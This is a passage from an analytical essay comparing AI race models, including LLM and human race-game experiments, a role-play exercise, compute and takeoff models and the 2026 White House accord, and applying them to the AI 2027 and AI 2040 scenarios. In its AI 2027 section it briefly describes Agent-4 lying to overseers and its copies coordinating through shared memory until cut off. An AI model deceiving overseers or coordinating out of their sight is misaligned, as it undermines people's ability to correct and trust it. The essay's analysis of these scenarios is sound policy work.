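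Only the two OpenAI models played races with three to five players. GPT-5-nano played unsafe 16 per cent of the time with three players, 27 per cent with four and 22 per cent with five, while GPT-5.4-nano stayed between 84 and 87 per cent. Adding players also changes the payoffs, so these figures don't isolate the effect of more rivals. The players divide the same income each round, but each pays the full cost of safety. When everyone plays safe, each player earns 1 unit per round in a two-player race but loses 0.2 in a five-player race.

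Position had no consistent effect in these larger races. With no personality in its instructions, GPT-5-nano made unsafe moves 33 per cent of the time when it was last and 20 per cent when it led. When the instructions described its company's executive as keen on risk, it made them 50 per cent of the time when last and 63 per cent when leading. The researchers suspect that selection causes this reversal, because players that make more unsafe moves are more likely to be in front. The same problem affects any comparison between people who are leading and people who are behind.

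### Language models as stand-ins

These personality descriptions were among the strongest influences on the models. The researchers wrote six, ranging from very cautious to very risk-seeking, and switching from the most cautious to the most risk-seeking raised unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. In people, measured risk preference had almost no relation to unsafe play. A simulation that tells one model it is a cautious American executive and another that it is a bold Chinese one may therefore mostly reflect the personalities its author assigned.

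The wording of the game can also matter. The researchers gave Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model that isn't among the seven, the same rules in eight different stories. It never played unsafe in a story about technology, whatever the cap, but did so up to a third of the time in others.

Qwen also had trouble following the game. It correctly answered 97 per cent of questions about the rules, but only 37 per cent of those that required working out the current state of the race and 17 per cent of those about expected payoffs. *Humans Are More Diverse* has no such test for the seven models in the main comparison. They may well do better, but until someone tests them, we can't tell from their choices whether they weighed the risks or simply reacted to words such as "safe". The human participants had to pass a comprehension test before they could race.

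Language models may still help researchers find confusing instructions or try out a design before paying people to play. To use a model to represent developers, researchers would need to show that it responds to rivals, risk and position as the relevant decision-makers do, and there are no data on how heads of AI companies play this game.

### Racing around a table

Some people who work on AI have played a much looser race game. Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, 2024) describe 43 sessions of Intelligence Rising, a role-playing exercise that three of them ran between September 2020 and July 2024. Usually 8 to 12 people split into four teams, one for the United States, one for China and two for technology companies. In at least ten sessions, more than half of the players worked in AI development or governance.

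On each turn, a team decides how to use its AI researchers and computing power and can take up to two actions it invents. It can keep some of these choices secret. Teams can negotiate, spy, sign treaties and go to war. If a team builds the most advanced AI in the game, a dice roll, influenced by earlier safety work, determines whether it is safe.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that when research was public, companies almost always raced. Company teams urged governments to take safety seriously but often neglected it themselves until late in the game. In almost every session, the facilitator offered the team about to deploy the most advanced AI the chance to wait, but no team delayed because of an imminent safety concern. In quite a few games, the side that was behind attacked the leader to stop it from deploying. The few agreements to slow down or develop AI jointly often broke down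 because someone cheated.

In other games, players stopped before reaching the most advanced systems and used the time to check safety. This often led to better outcomes, which is consistent with Fudenberg and Koh's finding that pacing has to begin early.

These results don't show what causes racing, because the facilitators didn't run comparable sessions with and without features such as a shared prize or inspections. In 2023 they added a set of AI governance policies to the game, but they left the sessions that used them out of the analysis.

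The rules also made this result more likely. Gruetzemacher and colleagues designed the game so that companies race ahead unless governments act early, and gave each team its own conditions for victory. They made AI progress faster in the game than they expected it to be in reality, to show players how quickly things might change. Teams often reached the most advanced AI on the final turn, so a team that waited might have had no later turn in which to deploy it. Their refusal to wait may therefore reflect the end of the game more than how a company would treat a safety warning.

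The three facilitators helped design the game, decided what happened when players tried something the rules didn't cover, and later wrote up the lessons. They had written records for only 17 of the 43 sessions. A fourth author collected their recollections separately before they discussed them, which helps keep the accounts independent, but the facilitators had already been exchanging experiences for years. They acknowledge these limits and note that many players came from networks already concerned about AI risk. This makes the lack of last-minute delays more striking, but it may also have led players to act out a familiar story about reckless companies.

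### Players, stakes and rules

Intelligence Rising had the most relevant players, but they had little to lose. The online participants could lose real money, though the prize was only £2 and a setback hurt nobody else. People might be more careful if their choices could harm others, or less careful if they faced pressure from investors and feared a rival government. The rewards in the language models' instructions had no consequences outside the game.

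In the experiment, players couldn't talk, make agreements or leave the race, and the unsafe move always had the higher payoff in the current round, so a high rate of unsafe play is weak evidence that developers would choose to race. Intelligence Rising allowed negotiation and put everyone at risk from an unsafe system, but its facilitators decided how well agreements worked.

The tendency to respond to an opponent's last move is the most credible of these findings, because the payoffs didn't force it and because, as Fernández Domingos and Han point out, people in repeated prisoner's dilemma experiments often copy their opponents in the same way. The tendency also bears on whether OpenBrain's restraint could influence DeepCent, although a company or government that decides by committee might react more slowly than an individual.

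A better test would have a computer choose the opponent's moves at random. The players' own habits couldn't then influence those moves, so any difference in how people replied would be an effect of the moves. The experimenters could also randomly assign some pairs to a version in which one player's setback wipes out both players' earnings, which would show whether people are more careful when they share the risk.

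## Joining a race game to a takeoff model

Most race models can show that competition makes developers less careful, but not how many months competition saves or how much risk it adds. Takeoff models produce dates, but their users have to assume how fast developers want to go. Gan combined the two by letting competing developers choose their speed through a takeoff. An earlier model had already linked computing power to safety choices, but it did not include calendar time.

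### When cheaper compute makes AI less safe

Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, let each developer buy compute at a market price and divide it between performance and safety. A developer's chance of winning is its own performance divided by everyone's. Its performance, p, and its safety, s, are

p = B × (performance compute)^β

s = A × (safety compute)^α × p^(−θ)

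Here s is the odds that the developer avoids causing a disaster, so an s of 4 means an 80 per cent chance of avoiding one. A and B measure how productive the developer is, and α and β measure how well safety and performance respond to extra compute. θ measures how much harder a system becomes to make safe as it gets more capable.

Suppose compute becomes cheaper and developers buy twice as much for both purposes. This multiplies s by 2^(α − θβ). If α and β are both 0.5 and s starts at 4, the chance of avoiding a disaster rises from 80 to 83 per cent when θ is 0.5, but falls to 74 per cent when θ is 2. Cheaper compute therefore makes a disaster more likely if θ is greater than α/β. Jensen and colleagues find that the same rule holds when identical developers choose their own split. They checked this numerically for many parameter values but did not prove it.

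A tax on chips could therefore make a race safer or more dangerous, depending on θ. Jensen and colleagues note that much less research exists on how compute affects safety than on how it affects performance. In the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, the effect of extra resources depends instead on how many firms are competing.

A government could also subsidise compute for only one developer. If the subsidy is large enough, rivals can no longer compete and the favoured developer can spend its spare compute on safety, so the risk falls towards zero. A small subsidy can increase the risk, because the race stays close and both sides have reason to invest more in performance.

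Whether to subsidise the more cautious developer depends on why it is more cautious. If it believes safety is hard to achieve and its rival thinks safety is very easy, helping the cautious one is safer, provided that only the winner can cause a disaster. But if the two differ in how much they fear a disaster, it is often better to help the less fearful one, because it skimps on safety when it is under pressure and a subsidy relieves that pressure. Cheap chips for a cautious OpenBrain might therefore make DeepCent so much more reckless that OpenBrain's extra safety work could not offset the added risk.

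Developers in this model buy compute once, and no time passes. The model therefore has no way for a year of safety research to make later systems safer, so it can't be used to study what a delay would achieve.

### A takeoff with safety research in it

Gan follows each developer from the Automated Coder to an AI that surpasses human experts in every field. At every moment the developer divides its compute among customers, capability research and safety research. At what Gan calls full speed, customers get 45 per cent, capability research 50 and safety research 5. Total compute doubles every six months.

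Capability, F, runs from 0 at the start of the takeoff to 1 at the end. It grows at the rate

φ(F) × √(research share × total compute)

Speed grows with the square root of research compute, so a developer needs four times as much compute to go twice as fast. The term φ(F) rises tenfold over the takeoff as AI helps with the research. At full speed the takeoff lasts 18 months, and the developer covers the second half of the capability scale in the last three months.

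If a developer keeps its research share at x per cent throughout, its takeoff lasts T months, where

2^(T/12) = 1 + √(50/x) × (2^1.5 − 1)

Cutting the research share from 50 to 25 per cent lengthens the takeoff only from 18 to about 22 months, because a slower developer has more compute by the time it reaches each later stage.

Safety research builds up a stock of knowledge, S, which reduces the danger of every later system:

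hazard rate = (state hazard + step hazard × speed) × e^(−S)

State hazard and step hazard correspond to the state risk and transition risk in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model. At the 5 per cent safety share, a year of research adds about 1.03 to S, which cuts all later hazard to 36 per cent of its level without that research. Half of this increase in S comes from learning that happens with no compute set aside for it.

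Over a full-speed takeoff, the cumulative hazard is 1.39, which gives a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. Three-quarters of that hazard falls in the last three months.

Delay gives safety knowledge more time to grow before each level of capability is reached, but it also exposes everyone to each level for longer. At full speed, each extra month lowers total hazard by about 0.108 through the first effect and raises it by about 0.026 through the second. After rounding, Gan puts the difference at 8.3 per cent a month and calls it the value of a month. That figure is a change in hazard, and one month's delay would lower the chance of catastrophe from 75 to about 73 per cent.

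### The price of one more month

Gan then makes three such developers compete. Each chooses one research share for the whole takeoff, and a catastrophe caused by any of them leaves all three with nothing. If there is no catastrophe, each keeps a business worth B, and one of them also wins a prize, Π, which is worth 3B. The chance of winning depends on arrival dates:

e^(−κT) / (the sum of e^(−κT) over all developers)

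κ is the contest's sensitivity to a head start. Gan's value is 0.075 per month, so being a year ahead multiplies a developer's odds against a rival by about 2.5. OpenBrain's two-month lead over DeepCent would give it only a 54 per cent chance in a two-way contest, whereas in the precipice model the higher score always wins.

If all three developers are level, each has a one-in-three chance of the prize. Arriving a month earlier raises one developer's chance by κ × 1/3 × 2/3, or 1.67 percentage points. This adds 0.05B to its expected payoff of 2B, an increase of 2.5 per cent. Receiving the payoff a month sooner is worth another 0.25 per cent, the monthly discount rate. A month's delay therefore reduces the developer's expected payoff by 2.75 per cent.

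The developer's own system accounts for a third of the total hazard. If the value of a month is V, its delay lowers the hazard by only V/3. The developer accepts the delay only if V/3 is at least 2.75 per cent, which means V must be at least 8.25 per cent.

For N developers with a discount rate of r, the same steps give

V/N ≥ r + κ(N − 1)π/N

where π is the prize's share of everything at stake, Π/(Π + NB), which is one half here. Multiplying by N gives the condition for accepting one more month:

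V ≥ Nr + κ(N − 1)π

With three developers, the right-hand side is about 8.3 per cent a month, made up of 0.25 for ordinary impatience, 0.50 for the hazard externality and 7.5 for the contest. If a common rule sets the same research share for all developers, nobody's odds of winning change and the whole hazard counts. The condition becomes V ≥ r, so a month's delay is worthwhile if it lowers the hazard by at least 0.25 per cent.

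The value of a month generally rises with the research share in Gan's baseline, so a higher threshold means a faster race:

| | Threshold (% a month) | Research share (%) | Takeoff (months) | Chance of catastrophe (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racing | 8.3 | 50 | 18 | 75 |
| Racing, but each developer counts all the hazard it adds | 2.75 | 3.1 | 37 | 33 |
| No contest, so speed doesn't affect who wins | 0.75 | 0.33 | 55 | 12 |
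| Common rule | 0.25 | 0.06 | 69 | 6 |

Racing makes the developers themselves worse off. Each one's expected payoff is more than three times as high under the common rule, after allowing for the longer wait.

The 69 months depend on compute doubling every six months for almost six years, to about 2,900 times its starting level. Without that growth, a developer could not finish the takeoff with only 0.06 per cent of its compute in research. By the end, that 0.06 per cent is more than three times the compute a full-speed developer used for research at the start. If a common rule can delay the takeoff by at most 12 months, perhaps because a foreign rival is catching up, the best research share is 7.7 per cent and the chance of catastrophe is 47 per cent.

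### Restraint by one developer, and by all

If one developer alone adopts the 0.06 per cent share, its rivals cut research from 50 to 35 per cent. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 per cent, which is 27 per cent of the reduction that the common rule achieves. The rivals slow down because each now has almost an even chance of the prize, so a further head start adds proportionally less to its expected gain. In this calibration, a slight cut by one developer has almost no effect on the others, but with a smaller prize it would make them speed up.

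Gan concludes that a voluntary pledge on speed would not hold, because at the agreed research share each developer would gain by speeding up again. This conclusion depends on developers choosing one share for the whole takeoff. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the threat of renewed racing can sustain an agreement.

Adding developers speeds up the race. With the prize and κ unchanged, the threshold is 5.0 per cent a month for two developers, 8.3 for three and 10.6 for four. Two developers put 11 per cent of their compute into research and run a 53 per cent risk, while four put in 95 per cent and run an 81 per cent risk. The four have no compute left for customers, but this doesn't lower their payoffs in the model, which don't include revenue during the takeoff.

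Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also found that developers favour speed more when the industry is more divided, but their model spreads a fixed pool of resources over more firms. Gan gives each new developer its own compute and assumes that adding developers leaves the industry's total hazard unchanged if everyone keeps the same research share. If each new developer instead adds its own hazard, developers may slow down as their number grows beyond three. Total risk still rises with each added developer across the cases Gan calculates, from one developer to five.

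Full publication removes the whole difference between racing and the common rule, so the threshold falls to r. If every developer publishes its capability findings immediately, all of them work from the same frontier and nobody can get ahead. Each developer's research also advances everyone's systems, so that developer faces the full hazard its work creates.

This openness differs from that in the precipice model, where developers learn how strong their rivals are but can still overtake them. Gan acknowledges that real publication would come late and leave out private research, and that foreign rivals could use the findings. The model also includes no hazard from other readers misusing the findings, so it probably understates the risk of publication.

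### Spending a safety gain on speed

When safety research becomes more productive, racing developers offset part of the gain by going faster. Each extra month of delay then prevents slightly less hazard, so they accept fewer months. The table shows what happens if safety research is more or less productive than Gan assumes, with everything else unchanged:

| Productivity of safety research (baseline = 1) | Risk if research stays at 50% | Research share when racing | Risk when racing |
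|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 86% | 95% | 89% |
| 1 | 75% | 50% | 75% |
| 1.25 | 63% | 61% | 66% |
| 1.5 | 51% | 78% | 59% |
| 2 | 32% | 95% | 44% |

In the last three rows, the faster race cancels 26 to 34 per cent of the safety gain. Developers also race harder in the first row, where safety research is less productive, because waiting adds too little safety to justify falling behind. If safety research achieved nothing, even a common rule would not slow development, since delay would only prolong exposure to dangerous systems.

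In earlier models, the extra risk developers take in response to a safety improvement can offset anywhere from none of the safety gain to more than all of it. In Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model web app for AI governance*, developers choose between safer and more capable systems. A breakthrough that makes capable systems safer also gives developers more reason to build riskier ones that can beat a rival, which can cancel the entire gain.

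The exception is a developer so close to the limit of performance that going further would cost too much. It can't turn a safety gain into much more performance, so the gain lowers the risk. Safety research may therefore help most when developers care least about safety, since those developers are the most likely to be at the limit. Gan's cap on research has a similar effect. At twice the baseline productivity, developers reach 95 per cent research and can't go any faster, and the share of the safety gain they cancel falls from 34 to 29 per cent.

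Modeling Cooperation also finds that a safety gain can raise the total risk, but only under restrictive assumptions that it considers highly unlikely in practice. In the model of Stafford and colleagues, states can hold back a risky technology until they know how to make it safer. In Gan's model, by contrast, developers adjust their speed gradually and none waits for a safer version before deploying, so a small safety improvement can't set off a sudden rush.

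Offsetting is a reason to be careful with estimates for a single developer. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, uses the same takeoff with one regulated developer and no rivals. The regulator moves compute from customers to safety, mostly early on, without changing the pace of capability research. Customers lose 11.5 per cent of their services during the takeoff, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 51 per cent. This result depends on the regulator setting the research share, because developers free to choose it would speed up.

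### The accord that left speed alone

President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026, together with leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. According to Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary*, it commits each company to four layers of control:

1. Internal controls that monitor what its models can do, how well aligned they are and whether they break into other systems.
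2. An internal team that checks that the controls work.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator.
4. A board committee that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

The accord is voluntary and says that in time "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". It doesn't establish a common auditor or testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out. It also has no penalties and no limit on how fast companies develop AI.

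Gan argues that the four layers will not slow the race. None of them changes the discount rate, the number of developers or the prize for arriving first, so the threshold for accepting a month's delay remains 8.3 per cent. Even if the layers became law, each company would still choose its own speed.

The accord could still lower the risk if the audits made companies do more safety work. If every developer raised its safety share from 5 to 25 per cent and kept research at 50 per cent, the risk under Gan's formulas would be about 46 per cent. But racing developers would raise research to 75 per cent, leaving nothing for customers, and the risk would be 54 per cent. With the same safety share and a common rule on speed, the risk would be 4 per cent.

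These figures don't measure how well the audits would work. An auditor might find a fault that takes months to fix, which would delay a company regardless of the research share it had chosen. Pacing in Fudenberg and Koh's model requires companies to see whether their rivals are holding back, and audits could help with that. But the accord doesn't require companies to publish the results, and a board committee has no obvious reason to show them to a competitor.

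A rule that did limit speed might resemble a proposal in AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*. It would require companies to use at least 70 per cent of their compute for outside customers and 25 per cent for published safety research, which leaves 5 per cent for capability research. In Gan's model, if all companies have a research share of 5 per cent, the takeoff lengthens to about 33 months and the risk falls to 40 per cent, even if safety stays at 5 per cent. The extra safety research should lower the risk further. The AI Futures Project expects some of that research to advance capabilities too, which would cancel part of the slowdown.

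### How much the calibration assumes

Racing developers finish in 18 months with a 75 per cent risk because Gan based the model on the AI Futures Project's worked example, which gives those figures only "for the sake of example". Gan assumed that racing developers put half their compute into research, then chose κ to produce this result. The 8.3 per cent is the value of a month at that speed, and the contest's 7.5 per cent is what remains after accounting for impatience and the hazard externality.

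κ therefore picks up any other reason for going fast, such as national rivalry or a belief that the danger is small. The race is also sensitive to it. With half the κ, developers put 8 per cent of their compute into research and the risk is 49 per cent. With twice the κ, they put in 95 per cent and the risk is 81 per cent.

The level of danger matters even more. Gan repeated the exercise with a 25 per cent chance of catastrophe at full speed. A developer then accepts a month's delay if it lowers the hazard by 1.7 per cent, and a common rule reduces the risk by 21 percentage points instead of 69.

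If the full-speed risk is below about 12 per cent, developers in the model race even without a contest to be first. At 10 per cent, a month's delay lowers the hazard by only 0.63 per cent, less than the 0.75 per cent that three developers require to accept the delay even when speed has no effect on who wins. Gan cites surveys in which the median AI researcher puts the risk at 5 to 10 per cent. A company whose leaders believed that would race without any prize for being first, and full publication would slow it only to the speed they would choose out of ordinary impatience.

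The share of the extra risk attributed to the contest also depends on which of the two causes of racing is removed first. Removing the contest first lowers the risk from 75 to 12 per cent, which closes 91 per cent of the gap between racing and the common rule. If developers first have to count all the hazard they add, the risk falls from 75 to 33 per cent, and removing the contest then closes the remaining 39 per cent of the gap. The average of the contest's two shares is 65 per cent.

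The answers differ because the two causes multiply each other. A developer that counts only a third of its hazard needs three times the safety benefit to give up the same advantage in the contest. With a full-speed risk of 25 per cent, removing the contest closes 69 per cent of the gap if it is removed first and 20 per cent if it is removed second. The average is 44 per cent, so the hazard externality is the larger cause.

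Gan estimates how well safety research works from another borrowed judgment, that a regime of safety checks could lower the risk from 75 to 40 per cent. Gan treats this reduction as the effect of a 12-month pause at the start of the takeoff. If such a pause instead left the risk above about 49 per cent, no value of κ would make developers choose a 50 per cent research share.

In the model, a pause at the start reduces risk more than the same 12 months of delay from a constant research share, which leaves the risk at 47 per cent. Safety knowledge gained early lowers the risk at every later stage, and waiting is safest while systems are still weak. The AI Futures Project argues instead that time is most useful late in the takeoff, when more capable AI can help with alignment. Gan's baseline excludes that benefit by assuming that safety research is equally productive at every level of capability.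 A writer who has OpenBrain pause late in the takeoff implicitly assumes that Agent-4 can help make its successors safe, which is hard to rely on if Agent-4 is itself under suspicion.

### Why a short takeoff makes the race harder to slow

The calibration also fails if the full-speed takeoff is shorter than about 13 months. Fitting the same 75 per cent risk into less time makes each month at a given level more dangerous, so delay adds more risk through exposure. An extra month of delay adds 6.4 per cent to the hazard this way in a nine-month takeoff, compared with 2.6 per cent in an 18-month one. The benefit from added safety knowledge is nearly the same in both, at 11.0 and 10.8 per cent respectively.

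Delay is then worth so little that a 50 per cent research share becomes worse than any nearby share, and a developer would do better by almost stopping or by going as fast as it could. According to Gan, the AI Futures Model's median forecasts for this period range from 9 to 18 months, so the fit fails for part of that range.

Gan therefore also tried keeping κ at 0.075 and letting developers choose any speed. The developers put 95 per cent of their compute into research if the full-speed takeoff lasts 9 or 12 months, 50 per cent if it lasts 18 months and 33 per cent if it lasts 36. The risk when racing is 77 per cent for the 9-month takeoff, 79 per cent for 12 months, 75 per cent for 18 and 66 per cent for 36. If the contest is removed first, its removal closes about 91 per cent of the gap in every case.

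In the joined model, faster AI progress can itself weaken a developer's reason to slow down, even if its rivals and the prize stay the same. Neither model can produce this result alone, because nobody chooses a speed in a takeoff model with a fixed research share, and the benefit of waiting doesn't depend on how quickly AI improves in a race model with a fixed hazard. If OpenBrain's researchers told its leaders that the takeoff would last nine months instead of 18, the leaders would have less time for safety work and, in the joined model, would also choose to spend less of it waiting.

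## How far the results carry over to scenarios

Race models produce conflicting results often enough that a scenario writer could find one to support almost any decision by OpenBrain. But most of the conflicts come from a few assumptions, and the writer can check which of them hold in the story.

| Change | Usual effect | Exception | Assumption behind the exception |
|---|---|---|---|
| More developers | More danger (Armstrong and colleagues, Han and colleagues, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, Gan) | Five can be slightly safer than two (Armstrong and colleagues) | Developers know only their own capability, and carelessness rarely changes who wins |
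| Knowing rivals' strength | More danger (Armstrong and colleagues) | Less danger (Armstrong and colleagues, Emery-Xu and colleagues) | Enmity is low, or luck largely decides the race |
| Knowing rivals' conduct | More restraint (Fudenberg and Koh) | Less restraint (*Racing to Ruin*) | Trust is in a narrow range where faster news makes it worth waiting for proof |
| A larger prize or more enmity | More danger (nearly all) | No clear reversal | None |
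| A larger lead | A more careful leader (Armstrong and colleagues, *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*) | A leader less willing to slow down (*Cooperating against Catastrophe*) | Slowing down lets the follower catch up |
| A higher risk of disaster | More restraint (Abraham and colleagues, *Cooperating against Catastrophe*) | No effect (*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*) | The rival will deploy anyway |
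| Restraint by one developer | Rivals slow down too (Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, Gan) | The rival exploits it (*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*) | The rival is behind and gains a much better chance of winning |

The most dependable result is that developers take more risks when losing would be worse for them. Whichever model they use, writers who want OpenBrain to be more cautious can therefore give its leaders less reason to fear a DeepCent victory.

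The disagreement about leads depends on how much of the lead a pause uses up. If OpenBrain is two months ahead, a two-week pause leaves it with most of its lead, as in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, while a six-month pause lets DeepCent catch up, as in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*.

The effect of one developer's restraint also depends on the number of rivals. When one of Gan's developers slows down slightly, the others have a better chance of the prize. This gives them more to gain from speed, but also more to lose in a disaster. Starting from a level race, they slow down only if

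Π/B > N(N − 2)

where Π is the prize, B is what every developer keeps if there is no catastrophe, and N is the number of developers. With two developers, any prize is large enough. With four, the prize has to be more than eight times B, and otherwise the rivals speed up if they can. A small slowdown by OpenBrain might therefore calm DeepCent in a two-way race but encourage its rivals in the AI Futures Project's variant, where two more American companies are one month behind.

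### Why OpenBrain slows down in *AI 2027*

In September 2027, OpenBrain's leaders are interested in shelving Agent-4, but they worry that a pause "could hand the AI lead to China, and with it, control over the future". In a race model, this worry assumes that enmity is high, that a two-month lead decides almost everything, and that DeepCent would continue if OpenBrain stopped. The leaders have little evidence for the last assumption.

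*AI 2027* contains some evidence to the contrary. In August, the White House believes it will lose catastrophically to China if it doesn't keep developing more capable AI. It would rather extend America's lead than negotiate a treaty, and Chinese overtures about arms control "lead nowhere". In October, after a whistleblower leaks the safety team's memo to the *New York Times*, China joins other countries in demanding a pause.

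China's demand for a pause is weak evidence that it would pause too, because a country that is behind gains when the leader pauses, even if it plans to keep going itself. But the Americans could have tested China's intentions by asking for inspections. In a stag hunt, OpenBrain would need only to be confident enough that DeepCent would also pause, not certain of it.

A new Oversight Committee of company and government representatives then considers the question. Those who want to continue argue that the evidence against Agent-4 is inconclusive. They add that slowing down would lose the lead unless the government sabotaged the Chinese project or negotiated a last-minute treaty, and they consider both unlikely. Their case therefore rests on a low estimate of the hazard and almost no hope that DeepCent would slow down too.

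In the slowdown ending, the committee votes 6–4 to slow down because of "immense public pressure as well as their own fears of misalignment". A higher hazard can represent the fears, but none of the race models includes public pressure. A modeller could add it as a political penalty for continuing, which would fall on OpenBrain and the American government but might not affect DeepCent.

DeepCent keeps racing, so what OpenBrain does next is not conditional restraint. OpenBrain first cuts off the shared memory that Agent-4's copies use to coordinate, and brings in several dozen outside researchers. After they catch Agent-4 lying, OpenBrain shuts it down and builds a more transparent system, Safer-1, which speeds up research 20-fold, compared with 70-fold for Agent-4.

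To protect the shrinking lead, the president effectively shuts down the AI projects of OpenBrain's five largest American rivals and sells most of their computing power to OpenBrain. OpenBrain's share of the world's AI computing power rises from 20 to 50 per cent, while China has 10 per cent. This resembles the large subsidy in Jensen and colleagues' model, which lets the favoured developer spend more on safety without losing the race. In the story, the extra computing power lets OpenBrain slow down and still stay ahead. A writer who kept the slowdown but removed the extra computing power would need another reason for OpenBrain to keep its lead.

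The two endings of *AI 2027* also don't show how likely each choice is. The racing ending was written first, by repeatedly asking what would happen next. The slowdown ending starts from the same point, but was written by asking what would most likely leave humans in control. It was harder to write because it had to reach a good outcome from a difficult situation. *AI 2027* favors slowing down over racing at the branch, but doesn't recommend the slowdown ending as a plan.

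Race models also count too many different outcomes as a safe win. Everyone dies in the racing ending of AI 2027, but in the slowdown ending the superintelligence obeys a committee of senior OpenBrain and government officials, "giving them power over the fate of humanity". OpenBrain's leaders might value that outcome at 1 on the scale used by Armstrong and colleagues. An American who isn't on the committee might value it much less, and might not greatly prefer it to a safe win by DeepCent.

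### The verified deal in *AI 2040*

In AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (July 2026), the two governments act before the race reaches that point. AI Futures Project calls the scenario, subtitled *Plan A*, a recommendation rather than a prediction. In the scenario, the governments' intervention delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

The plan favors delay mainly because a faster transition would leave too little time to deal with loss of control, concentrated power and job losses, or for governments to make policy. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the plan recommends a deal between all major world powers "to avoid a dangerous race to superintelligence", with a "verified slowdown" by the United States and China. Larsen, who spoke to Axios about the plan, wants development to take perhaps a decade instead of a year.

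This deal is close to pacing in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, where developers advance only as fast as safety research does. Verification corresponds to a short monitoring lag, and starting before systems become too dangerous avoids a long wait for safety research to catch up. The deal would also bind several companies in several countries, like Gan's common rule on research shares.

The economy can still grow under pacing. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes economic growth "roughly doubling every year" during the slowdown, with only 8 per cent of Americans in paid work by the mid-2030s. Fast growth makes pacing more attractive to the two governments in Fudenberg and Koh's model, because they give up less by not racing. But the model doesn't include workers, so it can't show whether voters would support a deal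 under which most of them stop working.

The plan differs from most race models in how it punishes cheating. Fudenberg and Koh describe it as one of two proposals that would sustain cooperation by threatening to sabotage or destroy a rival's data centres. In their own model, the only punishment is to resume racing, and the cheater keeps the lead it built up in secret. Destroying its data centres could remove that lead, so an agreement might hold even if cheating took longer to detect. An attack could also start a war, which the model leaves out.

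A ten-year delay would be hard to achieve by limiting research shares alone. In Gan's model, the chips available to each developer double every six months, so their number grows about a millionfold over ten years. For the takeoff to last that long, a developer would have to keep its research share at about 0.00016 per cent. A writer who follows Plan A therefore needs to explain what limits the growth of computing power, or how inspectors could catch a company using a tiny fraction of its chips for forbidden research.

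The developers in Gan's model would also choose a takeoff of 69 months, rather than ten years, if they decided jointly. Governments might want a longer one because they care about people outside the companies, and because adapting laws and institutions may take longer than alignment research. *AI 2040* gives reasons of this kind, but a scenario in which companies accept the delay voluntarily would need to give them some other benefit.

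### One branch point in three models

Suppose OpenBrain has a small lead and discovers a fault in its newest system. Its leaders have to decide whether to take the time to repair it while DeepCent is still racing.

In the precipice model, the decision to make the repair depends mainly on enmity. Suppose OpenBrain's lead is 0.1, enmity is 0.5, and everyone's capability is public. OpenBrain then chooses a safety level of 0.2. If the repair slows OpenBrain by the equivalent of 0.05 of capability, its lead halves and its safety level falls to 0.1. The chance of disaster rises from 80 to 90 per cent because OpenBrain cuts back on its other precautions. If enmity were only 0.05, OpenBrain could make the repair and still choose complete safety.

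This assumes that DeepCent knows how far the repair has set OpenBrain back. It also doesn't allow DeepCent to respond by slowing down, so announcing the fault can't lead to mutual restraint.

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the effect of the discovery depends on what it reveals. If it shows that any system above the safety threshold is more dangerous than OpenBrain thought, the discovery favours restraint. In the earlier example, raising the hazard from 0.9 to more than 1 makes it worthwhile for a leader at the threshold to slow down at least temporarily, even if DeepCent keeps racing.

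The discovery may instead show that safety research is further behind than anyone realised. OpenBrain would then already be above the threshold, and a pause would leave it exposed to danger until safety caught up. For two level developers in the same example, the longest wait that is better than racing on is:

| Constant hazard | Longest worthwhile wait (in the model's units of time) |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.12 |
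| 1.5 | 0.23 |
| 3 | 0.32 |
| 5 | 0.34 |
| 10 | 0.30 |

As the hazard rises from a low level, a longer wait becomes worthwhile, because racing exposes both developers to the hazard indefinitely. But when the hazard is very high, they probably won't survive the wait either, so they have less reason to give up current profits. In this example, waiting longer than about 0.34 units is never worthwhile, however high the hazard. A writer who makes OpenBrain's discovery more alarming could therefore make a pause less likely.

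Whether pacing holds also depends on how high DeepCent thinks the hazard is. A detection time of 0.3 units for cheating is too long for pacing to hold if DeepCent thinks the hazard is 0.6, but short enough if OpenBrain convinces it that the hazard is 0.9. OpenBrain therefore has a reason to show DeepCent its evidence against Agent-4. In *AI 2027*, the whistleblower makes part of that evidence public, but not as part of a plan to persuade DeepCent.

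Gan's model allows the pause to be measured in months. Suppose there are only two developers, OpenBrain is two months ahead, and repairing the fault takes two months. DeepCent draws level, so OpenBrain's chance of the prize falls to 50 per cent. As in Gan's baseline, the prize is worth three times what each developer keeps anyway. If DeepCent doesn't change its speed, the repair is worthwhile for OpenBrain if it improves the odds of avoiding a catastrophe by at least this much:

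| How much a lead matters | OpenBrain's chance of the prize without the repair | Chance of avoiding catastrophe must rise from 50% to |
|---|---|---|
| As in Gan's baseline | 54% | 52.5% |
| Twice as much | 57% | 54.7% |
| The first to arrive always wins | 100% | 80.4% |

With Gan's baseline values, OpenBrain should make the repair even if it reduces the danger only slightly. If the first to arrive always wins, the repair is worth making only if it removes most of the danger. If losing would also leave OpenBrain with nothing, no repair is worth making, because trading a certain win for an even chance halves its expected prize. OpenBrain's leaders believe something close to this last case when they fear handing China control over the future.

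So the writer has to decide how much OpenBrain would lose if DeepCent won, how many months the repair takes, how much those months change the odds of winning, and how much danger the repair removes. A line of dialogue about DeepCent being "just two months behind" doesn't specify any of these. If the repair is part of an agreement, the writer also has to decide how long cheating would go unnoticed.

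### What AI companies did in 2026

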